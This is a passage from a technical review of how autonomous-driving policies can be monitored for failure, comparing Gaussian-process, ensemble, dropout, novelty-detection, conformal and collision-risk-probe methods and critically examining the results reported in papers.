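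With the distance constraint, the deep-kernel method's score rose from 0.498 to 0.959. This increase overstates the constraint's benefit, because the constrained version also switched to a Wide ResNet architecture, and an ordinary Wide ResNet already reached 0.932. A fairer conclusion is that DUE gets most of the benefit of an ensemble with a fifth of the computation.

SNGP approximates the GP with a fixed number of random waves, and its uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even in regions with no data. In a one-dimensional example, the margin of error in such a region was wide after 1,000 training points but very narrow after a million. This matters for long driving logs, because a car recording 10 frames a second records a million frames in about 28 hours. DUE avoids the problem by using inducing points instead of random waves.

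DUE doesn't guarantee distance preservation either. A cap c below 1 would ensure that a residual layer never maps two different inputs to the same output, but van Amersfoort and colleagues used a cap of 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. They also acknowledge that the network's downsampling steps, which shrink the image, break the distance bound. Preserving distance between images also partly brings back the original problem, because an image with a pedestrian who changes few pixels can stay close to the image of the empty road in feature space without violating the lower bound. Distance preservation is more likely to help with scenes that look very different from the training data than with a small object that changes what the driver should do.

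### RoCA puts a GP inside a driving policy

*RoCA* (2025), by Yasarla, Han and colleagues at Qualcomm, attaches a GP to the tokens of an existing end-to-end policy rather than to raw pixels. Each token is a list of numbers summarising the situation of the policy's own car or of a nearby vehicle. The GP predicts each vehicle's trajectory from its token.

It does so from a codebook of 112 groups, each with 64 learned tokens and 64 matching trajectories from human driving. A small classifier assigns the new token **e** to a group, and the GP then predicts

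trajectory = group average + κ(**e**, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W

where κ is the kernel, B holds the group's tokens and W holds their trajectories with the group average subtracted. The matrix to invert is only 64 × 64, so cost stops being a problem. The grouping also keeps left turns and right turns apart, which helps to avoid averaging two good manoeuvres into a bad one.

Yasarla and colleagues use the GP mainly as a teacher, training the policy to match the GP's trajectories as well as the human ones. They use the GP's variance to set how much each prediction error counts in training. They say this gives uncertain cases more importance, but their printed loss divides the error by the variance, which gives those cases less. They also use the variance to choose which scenes from a new city to train on.

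The cross-city test used nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. These are the results in Singapore for two policies trained in Boston, with the average distance from the human's path over three seconds and the rate of collisions with recorded vehicles:

| Training | VAD-T: error | VAD-T: collisions | SparseDrive-S: error | SparseDrive-S: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 1.245 m | 0.430% | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
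| Boston only, with RoCA | 1.178 m | 0.211% | 0.791 m | 0.154% |
| Then fine-tuned on Singapore | 1.193 m | 0.263% | 0.544 m | 0.114% |
| Then adapted to Singapore with RoCA | 0.946 m | 0.178% | 0.492 m | 0.096% |

RoCA helps in every comparison, but the collision rates are based on few events. Even if all of the roughly 6,000 validation samples came from Singapore, 0.430% and 0.211% would correspond to about 26 and 13 collisions. The test is also open-loop, so drift can't develop. For the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, the paper reports identical results for all scenes and for turns only, which is almost certainly a copying error.

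The variance was useful for choosing training data. When Yasarla and colleagues adapted SparseDrive-S with RoCA on 10% of the Singapore data, the error was 0.604 metres if they picked the scenes with the highest variance and 0.656 metres if they picked scenes at random.

RoCA is not a risk score. It doesn't count the policy's departures from safe driving, and nobody has tested its variance as a predictor of crashes. It would also be awkward to use as a monitor, because RoCA trains the policy to agree with the GP, so the differences between them are small partly by design. The two also share an encoder. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the token, and the policy and the GP can make the same mistake.

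### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A simpler way to get uncertainty from a network is to train several copies from different random starting weights and measure how much their outputs differ. Suppose five networks steer 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees on a familiar bend, and −1, 0, 2, 3 and 6 degrees in an unfamiliar scene. The average is 2 degrees both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 2.7 degrees.

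Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units in the network at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 32 times, they get 32 slightly different outputs and can use their spread as an uncertainty estimate. Both methods remain common baselines in trajectory prediction, for example in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

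Neither fully replaces the GP monitor, which compares the policy's action with what safe drivers did. An ensemble's spread measures disagreement between networks trained on the same driving, so it stays small for a bad habit that the drivers shared, such as rolling through stop signs. The spread can therefore stand in for the GP's variance v(x*) but not for its standardised residual. To approximate the residual, engineers could train a separate ensemble on carefully selected safe drivers and measure how far the policy's action lies from that ensemble's average, allowing for the normal scatter between drivers.

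### Where to set the alarm: two early experiments

A spread of 2.7 degrees means little until someone decides how much is too much. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger*, took the threshold from human takeovers. Their method changes DAgger so that the expert watches the policy drive, takes full control when it seems unsafe, and hands control back after recovering. Each takeover adds training data and a record of the ensemble's "doubt" at that moment:

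d = ‖diag(C)‖₂

where C is the covariance matrix of the networks' steering and speed commands. The alarm threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, since by then the policy is closest to its final form.

In simulation, the car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy from positions with doubt below and above the threshold. It had 0.6 collisions per kilometre from low-doubt positions and 7.5 from high-doubt ones, and it left the road 20 times as often from the high-doubt positions. The threshold therefore separated worse positions from better ones, but the collision rate was unsafe even from the better ones. The policy received seven accurate numbers, such as the distances to the lane edges and to the nearest obstacles, so the experiment didn't test whether doubt works on video.

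In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues at Oxford used camera images to train Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. The exact distribution is too hard to compute, so they compared three approximations: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the weights by simulating a physical process; variational inference, which fits a Gaussian distribution over the weights; and Monte Carlo dropout.

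The controller's confidence is the share of sampled networks that steer within a small distance ε of the chosen angle. A standard bound gives the number of samples n needed to estimate this share to within θ, except with probability γ:

n > (1 / 2θ²) log(2/γ)

Keeping the error within 0.05, with a 5% chance of exceeding it, requires 738 samples. The car slowed down when confidence fell below 0.7, and braked and called for the driver when it fell below 0.6. The car could also slow down in response to a separate measure of disagreement.

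In unfamiliar conditions with a parked vehicle ahead, these rules raised the estimated probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90 for the controller that used variational inference. In familiar conditions, the car never stopped unnecessarily. The result is encouraging, but the test favoured the method because Michelmore and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose near the obstacle in simulated runs.

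The dropout controller generalised badly in their roundabout test. It was the only one with a perfect safety score in the weather it had trained in, but its overall score was 0.58 once the test included rain, compared with 0.91 for variational inference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes the fewest assumptions about the weights and approximates the uncertainty more faithfully, but it scored 0.77, below variational inference, because its widely spread steering often took the car outside the safety boundary.

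### Newer comparisons

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) directly compares ensembles and dropout for camera-based steering. It uses copies of Nvidia's lane-keeping network in a simulator, with 265 failures caused by bad weather or by faults that researchers planted in the network. An alarm counted if it came one to three seconds before the car left the road.

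| Method | Alarms that were correct | Failures detected | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |

Dropout took less compute to train than the small ensemble but ran more slowly, because it needed 32 passes instead of 5. It detected about as many failures but raised many more false alarms. SelfOracle, a detector based on image reconstruction, did about as well as dropout on a combined measure that favours catching failures.

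The figures are probably optimistic. Grewal and colleagues chose the best configurations and thresholds using the same simulations they report results on, and they had only one normal simulation of safe driving for each of the three test sets. On ordinary roads, where failures are much rarer, a far smaller share of alarms would be correct. The ensemble of five also gave limited warning in moderate rain, fog and snow, detecting every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead.

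Dropout looks better in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), which covers 113,000 simulated episodes. Of the tenth of episodes with the lowest uncertainty, 1.0% ended in a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to finish, compared with 15.0% of the tenth with the highest. A simple formula fitted to training maps converted uncertainty into a failure probability, and on new maps its predictions differed from the observed rates by 1.4 percentage points on average. That error is small relative to a 15% failure rate but larger than a 1% rate, so the average alone doesn't establish that the formula is accurate for the rare failures of a good policy.

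Dropout can also give more reliable error margins than an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested both methods on networks that approximate physical simulations of a bumper beam. An ensemble of ten networks predicted the outcome more accurately, but its error margins were much too narrow, while dropout's margins covered the true values. The task is far from driving, but the result is a reason to test both methods on the driving policy instead of assuming that ensembles are better.

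Many driving policies still have neither. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call current end-to-end systems "uncertainty-blind" in *SUPER-AD*. Their camera-based planner estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous or poorly visible scenes. Ensembles target epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. The planner could therefore still assign low uncertainty to a clear view of something entirely new.

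A policy with good uncertainty estimates still needs a sensible way to respond to them. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tested a fallback that replaced the plan with one from a short list of safe manoeuvres whenever the planner's uncertainty was high. The share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 98.4% to between 99.1% and 99.7%, depending on the uncertainty measure. But the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to 13.2 or less, and the overall driving score fell from 90.3 to about 65. A less drastic rule can avoid this drop in score. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025), the planner drew 128 candidate paths for each scene, and a simple safety rule based on those paths improved its driving score by 1.7% in simulation.

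## How can a monitor tell that a scene lies outside the training data?

Ensembles and dropout measure how uncertain a policy is about its own output. A monitor can instead estimate from the scene alone whether the training data contained anything like it. Training such a monitor requires only examples of familiar driving, not recorded failures, and one monitor can serve several policies trained on the same images.

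The monitor gives each image or short clip a score, which usually measures how badly a network reconstructs the image, how far the image lies from the training images in a learned feature space, or how badly a model predicts what comes next. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues also includes generative methods, which are closely related to reconstruction.

### Reconstruction error and SelfOracle

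An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image x into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds an image x′ from the list. The score is the average squared error over the P pixel values:

e(x) = (1/P) Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

The short list has room only for patterns that are common in the training images, so unfamiliar scenes usually come out worse.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this score in SelfOracle, an early monitor for policies that steer from camera images. To choose a threshold, they fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. If each pixel's error is roughly Gaussian, the sum of the squares roughly follows a gamma distribution, which has only positive values and a long right tail:

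f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

In the paper's example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error, α/β, is 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.0099. An engineer would set the threshold at 0.056 to limit false alarms to 5% of normal frames, or at 0.065 to limit them to 1%. SelfOracle compares the threshold with the average error over several recent frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

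Stocco and Calzana tested three steering networks on three simulated tracks, in 72 drives of two laps each. Nine drives had normal conditions, and the rest added darkness, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The comparison method was DeepRoad, which measures an image's distance from the training images in a feature space. These are the results at the 5% setting:

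| Method | Failures detected | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Simple autoencoder | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 30% |
| Next-frame predictor | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 31% |
| DeepRoad | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12% |

A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. The paper's introduction gives the 77% figure with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the detailed results put that false-alarm rate at 4.6%. At the setting with a 1% false-alarm rate, the variational autoencoder detected only 56% of failures.

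Stocco and Calzana take 4.6% as close enough to the intended 5% to be evidence that the gamma distribution fits. The comparison is indirect, because they set the threshold for single frames and then counted three-second windows. The next-frame predictor's AUROC was 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924, but its fitted threshold was so high that it missed nine in ten failures.

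SelfOracle predicted failures nearly as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to them. However, Stocco and Calzana warn that the simulated weather was unusual for much of each drive. The monitor therefore probably detected conditions in which failures were likely, rather than the approach of a particular failure.

Reconstruction error is poor at detecting small objects. If the autoencoder fails to reproduce the distant pedestrian in the previous section's example, the average squared error rises by 0.0009 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the gamma distribution above. A powerful autoencoder can also rebuild a completely unfamiliar scene quite well, because it has learned to copy edges and textures in general.

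Reconstruction error can also raise false alarms over harmless detail. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos notes that variational autoencoders struggle to reproduce fine detail, which may not affect the policy's output. He multiplies the error at each pixel by a saliency map, which estimates how much that part of the image influenced the policy. This should reduce false alarms from details such as leaves on a tree. But if the policy ignores a pedestrian, the saliency there is low, so the weighting also suppresses an error that the monitor needs to catch.

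### Distance and density in a feature space

Feature-based detectors compare short lists of learned features instead of pixels. Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network φ to place the training images close to a fixed centre c, and scores a new image by its squared distance from that centre:

score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

A network could achieve a perfect training result by mapping every image to c, an extreme form of the feature collapse described earlier. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) takes the usual precaution of omitting the network's bias terms, the constants that would make this collapse easy.

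Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, train the network on a different task, which is to tell each training image apart from all the others. The network then gives every image 128 features, scaled so that each image becomes a point v on a sphere of radius one. They fit a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere:

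density(v) = C exp(κ μᵀv)

where μ is the average direction of the training images, κ measures how tightly they cluster around it, and C is a constant. Since κ and C are the same for every image, ranking images by density is the same as ranking them by their angle from μ.

A single average direction is a crude summary of varied driving. Suppose half the training images show motorways and half show city streets, in two tight clusters at right angles to each other. The average direction is then 45 degrees from both clusters. A strange scene that lies exactly in that direction gets the highest possible density, although it resembles neither motorways nor city streets. A mixture of several such distributions would fix this. Ranjbar and colleagues expect that a mixture would improve benchmark results but make the method less general.

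One monitor was trained on 12,454 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a public dataset of American driving, and tested on whether it could separate other clear daytime images from images of unfamiliar conditions. It was compared with a convolutional autoencoder.

| Unfamiliar condition | AUROC, autoencoder | AUROC, von Mises-Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Dusk or dawn | 0.64 | 0.69 |
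| Night | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The feature-based monitor has a large advantage in rain and a small one at night. Both sets of figures would probably be higher with better labels, because some images labelled "rainy" look clear and others are mislabelled.

In the SelfOracle experiment, the autoencoders beat DeepRoad, the feature-based method, by a wide margin. But DeepRoad took its features from a network trained on general photographs and reduced them to three numbers per image. The quality of the features probably matters more than whether the monitor measures reconstruction error or distance.

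Ranjbar and colleagues also trained the monitor on 4,571 images without pedestrians and tested it on 1,000 images, of which 379 had pedestrians. The AUROC was 0.73, and it rose to 0.79 when the monitor received three consecutive frames together with the driver's actions. They attribute the gain to people driving differently near pedestrians, which means that the monitor was partly detecting the human driver's reaction. In an automated car the actions would come from the policy, and if the policy overlooked a pedestrian, its actions would not include a reaction for the monitor to detect.

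### Error in predicting the next state

Some changes are invisible in any single image. If a car's engine responds more strongly than it did in training, the road looks the same but the car moves differently. Detecting this requires a model M that predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a, and a comparison with what actually happens:

D = M(s, a) − s′

Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, built such a detector for a simulated car that had learned by reinforcement learning to brake for an obstacle. Every tenth of a second, the car received its speed and an estimate of the distance to the obstacle from a vision network. In familiar conditions the prediction errors average roughly zero, so the detector tests whether their mean D̄ over the last T steps is too far from zero:

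τ = D̄ / (σ̂ / √T)

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the errors. Because some situations are noisier than others, a second network estimates σ̂ for each one.

Gardille and Ahmad tested two changes, both serious enough to make the car sometimes hit the obstacle. The detector's AUROC was 0.82 when they increased the car's acceleration by 10%, and 0.93 when they added heavy rain at sunset, which caused the vision network to overestimate the distance. They didn't compare the detector with any other method, so a simple image monitor might have done just as well in the rain.

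The detector's results became significant only after about 50 steps, or five seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres. More steps help because averaging makes smaller deviations detectable. At the 5% level, a single error has to be about two standard deviations from zero to be significant, while the mean of 50 independent errors needs to be only 0.28 standard deviations away. The method therefore suits lasting changes, such as worn brakes, much better than sudden events, such as a child running into the road.

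It also can't detect a mistake if the estimated state still changes as expected. If the vision network always placed the obstacle 10 metres too far away, the estimated distance would still shrink at the rate the car's speed implies, so the prediction error would stay near zero until the car hit the obstacle.

### A separate expert for each kind of event

*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents Xen, which combines three detectors, called "experts", so that each catches anomalies the others miss. One detects unusual scenes, another detects unusual interactions between two road users, and the third detects unusual behaviour by a single road user. Xen uses video from a forward-facing camera and is trained only on normal driving.

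The scene expert predicts the next frame from the previous four and scores the error on a logarithmic scale:

s = 10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

If the error is normally 0.001, the score is −30. When the car itself swerves, most of the image changes unexpectedly, so the error rises to 0.01 and the score to −20. But if two distant cars collide in 0.5% of the frame and the error there rises fiftyfold to 0.05, the average error over the whole frame rises only to 0.00125, and the score rises by less than one point.

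Slow accidents are also hard to detect from frame prediction, because a car that slides gently into the one ahead produces smooth, predictable video. The scene expert therefore has a second part, which reconstructs depth and motion. A car ahead that is closer than it ever gets in normal driving is hard to reconstruct, even at low speed. This part doesn't use colour, so a brightly painted car doesn't raise an alarm.

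The interaction expert reconstructs the paths of two road users together. Two cars closing on each other without braking form an unusual pair, even if each moves smoothly on its own. The expert's overall score is the average over the pairs closest to each other, which can dilute the score of a dangerous pair. If nine pairs score 1 and a colliding pair scores 10, the average is 1.9. The maximum may be worth testing here, because Lyu and colleagues found that the largest residual mostly did better than the average on freeway traffic.

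The behaviour expert predicts where each road user will go and checks whether successive predictions agree. A Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then combines all the scores into one.

Ji and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on a large set of real road videos. They also corrected a flaw in the usual test, which rescaled the scores within each video so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A car can't do this while driving because it would need the rest of the video. Rescaling also gives every video a peak of 1, even an uneventful one whose raw scores range only from 0.01 to 0.02.

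### Conformal anomaly detection

Each of these scores still needs an alarm threshold, and SelfOracle's depends on the errors following a gamma distribution. Inductive conformal anomaly detection removes that assumption. Engineers set aside n calibration images that played no part in training the detector and compute their scores α₁, …, αₙ. For a new image with score α, the p-value is

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ α, plus 1) / (n + 1)

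If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when p is no larger than a chosen level ε.

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the new image itself. Cai and Koutsoukos leave them out, which would give 4/999, or 0.004. The difference matters most when the new score is the highest, because their formula then gives p = 0. That implies a familiar image could never score so high, but one of the 1,000 images must have the highest score even if all of them are familiar.

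A familiar image raises a false alarm with probability at most ε if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks (ties only make alarms rarer), so the chance that p ≤ 0.005 is at most 0.005. The guarantee holds for any score and any distribution.

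The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate on familiar scenes to ε, but it does not ensure that the monitor detects unfamiliar ones. With ε set to 0.5%, a random score would meet the guarantee and flag 0.5% of images, familiar or not. The limit also applies only to the average over all familiar driving. If tunnels make up 10% of that driving and always get the highest scores, the monitor can raise false alarms on 5% of tunnel images and none anywhere else.

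A small calibration set limits how low a p-value can go. Cai and Koutsoukos used 127 calibration images in one experiment. If one is added to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value, the smallest possible value would be 1/128, or 0.0078, so a monitor with a threshold of ε = 0.005 could never raise an alarm.

### When the next frame is nearly the same

Successive video frames aren't exchangeable, because a shuffled video is easy to tell from the original. If a frame contains something odd, the next twenty probably do too. At ten frames a second, a per-frame false-alarm rate ε of 0.005 produces 180 false alarms an hour in familiar driving. These come in bursts, as they do with the Gaussian process.

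A natural response is to require several small p-values before raising an alarm, since a single image is weak evidence, as *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) notes. One way to add up the evidence is a martingale, which works like a gambler's stake in a fair game. The stake starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it:

M = Π b pᵢ^(b−1)

where b is a number between 0 and 1. If the p-values are independent and uniform, as they should be for familiar images, the average multiplier is exactly 1. The stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With b = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the stake by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.005 multiplies it by 7.1. One small value soon fades, but three in a row raise the stake from 1 to 354. Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values of b, so they don't have to choose one.

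The 1% limit fails if the p-values are correlated. Suppose a roadside sign gives p = 0.005 in ten nearly identical frames. The martingale grows by a factor of about 300 million, even though the sign is the only unusual object. Cai and Koutsoukos note that over a long drive the martingale would keep growing even in familiar conditions.

They use two remedies. With deep SVDD, they calculate the martingale only over a sliding window of recent frames, so old evidence drops out. Within a short window, they argue, the scene hardly changes and the frames differ mainly by noise. With a variational autoencoder, they generate several variations of the current frame and calculate a p-value for each. A running sum then accumulates the evidence over time:

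Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

The sum grows only while log M stays above the allowance δ. Using ten similar frames, or ten variations of one frame, does not restore the guarantee, because the observations are still not independent. The alarm thresholds therefore have to come from trial drives.

Two detectors, Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, were tested on a simulated car that approached a stationary one at 90 to 100 km/h. The car's vision network had been trained with rain of up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 92 of 200 runs the rain rose above 20, which changed the image but not the tyres' grip. Deep SVDD with a ten-frame window detected all 92, on average 0.9 seconds after the rain passed 20, and raised no false alarms in the other 108 runs. A lower threshold reduced the delay to 0.7 seconds but caused one false alarm. Deep SVDD took about 2 milliseconds per frame, compared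 with 37 for the autoencoder when it generated ten variations.

This is a good result for a windowed test, but Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by a search, apparently on the same runs. The 108 familiar runs also add up to only about 13 minutes of driving if each lasted about seven seconds, like the one they describe in detail.

### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong decisions

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the method on an end-to-end policy that drove round a corner where black lines had been painted to steer it off course. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In these runs, the alarm detected the painted lines every time but was useless for predicting whether the car would crash.

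Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three questions that a monitor might answer:

- Is the system inside its operational design domain, the conditions its maker intended it for?
- Does the input resemble the training data?
- Is the input within the model's scope, meaning the set of inputs that this particular model handles acceptably?

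The framework was developed for aircraft that find the runway by camera, but its distinctions apply equally to cars. A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones, so a novelty detector is at best a rough guide to the model's errors. The scope, meaning the set of inputs a model handles well, is also specific to each model. If engineers retrain a policy on the same images with different settings, it may start to fail on different inputs, while a novelty monitor trained on those images would give the same scores as before.

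Hodge and colleagues give an example of the same gap with traffic signs. Engineers may choose the training settings with the best overall accuracy and end up with a model that never learned one particular sign. Hodge and colleagues count such cases as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, while Dario and colleagues put them in a separate category. The separate category is more useful for testing because it makes clear that a monitor for model errors has to be judged against those errors, not against labels such as "rain".

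A simple calculation shows how much can be lost between the two. Suppose a novelty detector is perfect and raises an alarm in every unfamiliar scene and no familiar one. Its AUROC for predicting the policy's errors is then

AUROC = ½ (1 + a − b)

where a is the share of the policy's errors that occur in unfamiliar scenes and b is the share of its correct decisions that do. If a is 40% and b is 10%, the AUROC is 0.65, even though the detector's AUROC for novelty is 1. In the runs with painted lines, every scene was unfamiliar, so a and b were both 100% and the AUROC for predicting a crash was 0.5.

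When b is high, the monitor raises many unnecessary alarms. A bend needs the same steering at dusk as at noon, and a policy that handles low light well doesn't need a warning every evening. In the SelfOracle test, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9% in changed conditions that the car was still handling. If every alarm stopped the car, it would stop in weather it could have driven through.

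When a is low, most errors happen without an alarm. The unlearned traffic sign is one example, and Bogdoll's finding that a perception model failed mostly in seemingly normal situations suggests that such cases may be common. Errors can also go undetected when the rules change. A policy that learned to turn right at a red light where this is legal may do the same in a city that forbids it, and the junction can look familiar. The lack of a novelty alarm therefore doesn't justify switching off checks on the policy's actions, such as the Gaussian-process residual.

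Novelty scores are more dependable for whole sets of images than for single moments. Ranjbar and colleagues trained a network on 729 clear daytime images to label each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, then tested it on day and night scenes. Its errors generally rose with the novelty score, but with some scatter. Bogdoll and colleagues describe an autoencoder-based detector that compares batches of images with the training data. Its score correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy on other datasets. A developer could use such scores to decide which cities or weather conditions need more training data, even if the scores can't show exactly when the policy will make a mistake.

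## Can a policy's own plan and internal signals warn of failure?

A novelty detector measures only how unfamiliar a scene is. Other monitors estimate whether the policy's current plan will end in a collision, usually from the plan itself or from numbers the policy's network has already computed.

To learn to predict failures, a monitor needs examples labelled as failures, which are scarce in real driving. One source is recorded drives. Suppose a human driver stopped for a crossing van, but the policy, given the same images, plans to continue. Its planned position two seconds ahead overlaps the van's recorded position at that time, so the plan is labelled a collision even though nobody crashed. This label assumes that the van's driver wouldn't have reacted. The other source is a simulator, where the policy can crash, but the traffic it encounters is simulated.

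### RiskMonitor

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CATPlan*, trained a small network to predict collisions from the tokens inside two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. A later version of the paper renames the network RiskMonitor. It works as follows:

1. The planner processes the camera images and produces a planning token, from which it will compute its path. It also produces motion tokens for each nearby road user, one for each way that road user might move.
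2. RiskMonitor merges the motion tokens into one per road user. A transformer decoder then combines them with the planning token, giving more weight to the road users that matter most for the plan.
3. A final small network turns the result into a collision probability between 0 and 1.

RiskMonitor's labels come from a penalty used to train the planner, which applies when a planned path comes too close to another road user's recorded path. RiskMonitor learns to predict whether this penalty is above zero. Xiong and colleagues ignore the penalty's size because it doesn't account for speed, so a large penalty doesn't necessarily mean a severe crash.

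Collisions are rare even among these labels, so the researchers split the harmless plans into several groups, train one network on each group plus all the collisions, and average the networks' outputs. With 100 collisions, 2,000 harmless plans and five groups, each network trains on 100 collisions and 400 harmless plans. Each collision gets a weight of 0.8 and each harmless plan 0.2, so the two classes have equal total weight.

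The rule-based alternative uses the planner's forecasts of where others will go. At each future time step k, it treats a road user's position as a Gaussian mixture with one component per forecast path, and takes the highest density that the planned path runs through:

risk = max over k of Σ πₘ N(xₖ; yₖₘ, kσ²I)

where xₖ is the car's planned position, yₖₘ the road user's position on forecast path m, and πₘ that path's probability. The spread grows with k because later positions are less certain.

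Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images from ten recorded drives and adds a vehicle on a collision course. These are the results from the first version of the paper:

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Correct alarms when catching half the collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.494 | 0.431 | 49.8% |
| Small network on the planning token alone | 0.647 | 0.565 | 56.4% |
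| RiskMonitor | 0.706 | 0.667 | 67.5% |

The paper's main result is a 54.8% improvement over the Gaussian mixtures in average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds. But the mixtures scored slightly worse than chance, which would give about 0.46 because 46% of the test cases were collisions. A plausible reason for their low score is that the planner had already used the same forecasts to choose its path, and the remaining collisions involved road users whose movements it forecast wrongly. Monte Carlo dropout has a related weakness, since a planner can make the same mistake on every pass.

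RiskMonitor's result is modest. It caught half the collisions with 67.5% of its alarms correct, which implies false alarms on about a fifth of the harmless plans. The share of correct alarms would be much lower on real roads, where collisions are far rarer. On the ordinary drives in nuScenes, it caught the same share of collisions, but only 45.6% of its alarms were correct. Xiong and colleagues found that RiskMonitor was limited mainly by differences between recorded drives, so a test built from ten drives is a weak guide to its performance in new places.

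### What the 66.5% improvement measures

The later version of the paper connects RiskMonitor to a simple braking policy and reports a 66.5% improvement. It doesn't name the baseline, but the figure matches the fall in UniAD's average collision rate on NeuroNCAP, from 68.7% with the planner's usual last-moment path adjustment to 23.0% with braking:

(68.7 − 23.0) / 68.7 = 66.5%

The 66.5% figure is a relative reduction in crashes within staged emergencies, where most runs would otherwise end in a collision. It doesn't measure the share of collisions that RiskMonitor predicts, or the share it would prevent on real roads. The collision rate also doesn't penalize needless braking. A car that braked at any hint of danger would avoid most stationary obstacles too, so the fairest comparison would be with a cruder monitor that brakes equally often.

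In the frontal scenarios, the car still crashed in 53% of runs. RiskMonitor also missed collisions when UniAD had failed to detect an object. It takes UniAD's tokens as input rather than the images, so it cannot detect risk from an object that has no token.

### A lighter probe, trained on a policy's own failures

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated failures instead of recorded paths. Three policies (UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer) drove 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The researchers recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route, and labelled a frame as positive if one of these failures occurred within the next two seconds.

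Their monitor, the Structured Representation Probe (SRP), leaves the policy unchanged and reads three kinds of token: "actor" tokens for other road users, "ego" tokens for the car's own motion and plan, and "map" tokens for the road. Each token x gets a linear score ℓ = w·x + b, with separate weights for each kind. SRP then combines the N scores into one:

g = log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓᵢ)), risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

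This lets a single high-scoring token raise the overall risk without determining it alone. If 99 tokens score −3 and one scores 3, a plain average gives a risk of 0.05, the maximum gives 0.95, and SRP gives 0.20. The probe has between 800 and 2,300 parameters and adds at most 2.7% to the policy's running time.

Liang and colleagues compared SRP with three other monitors, of which the best was generally temporal consistency, a measure of how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless frames:

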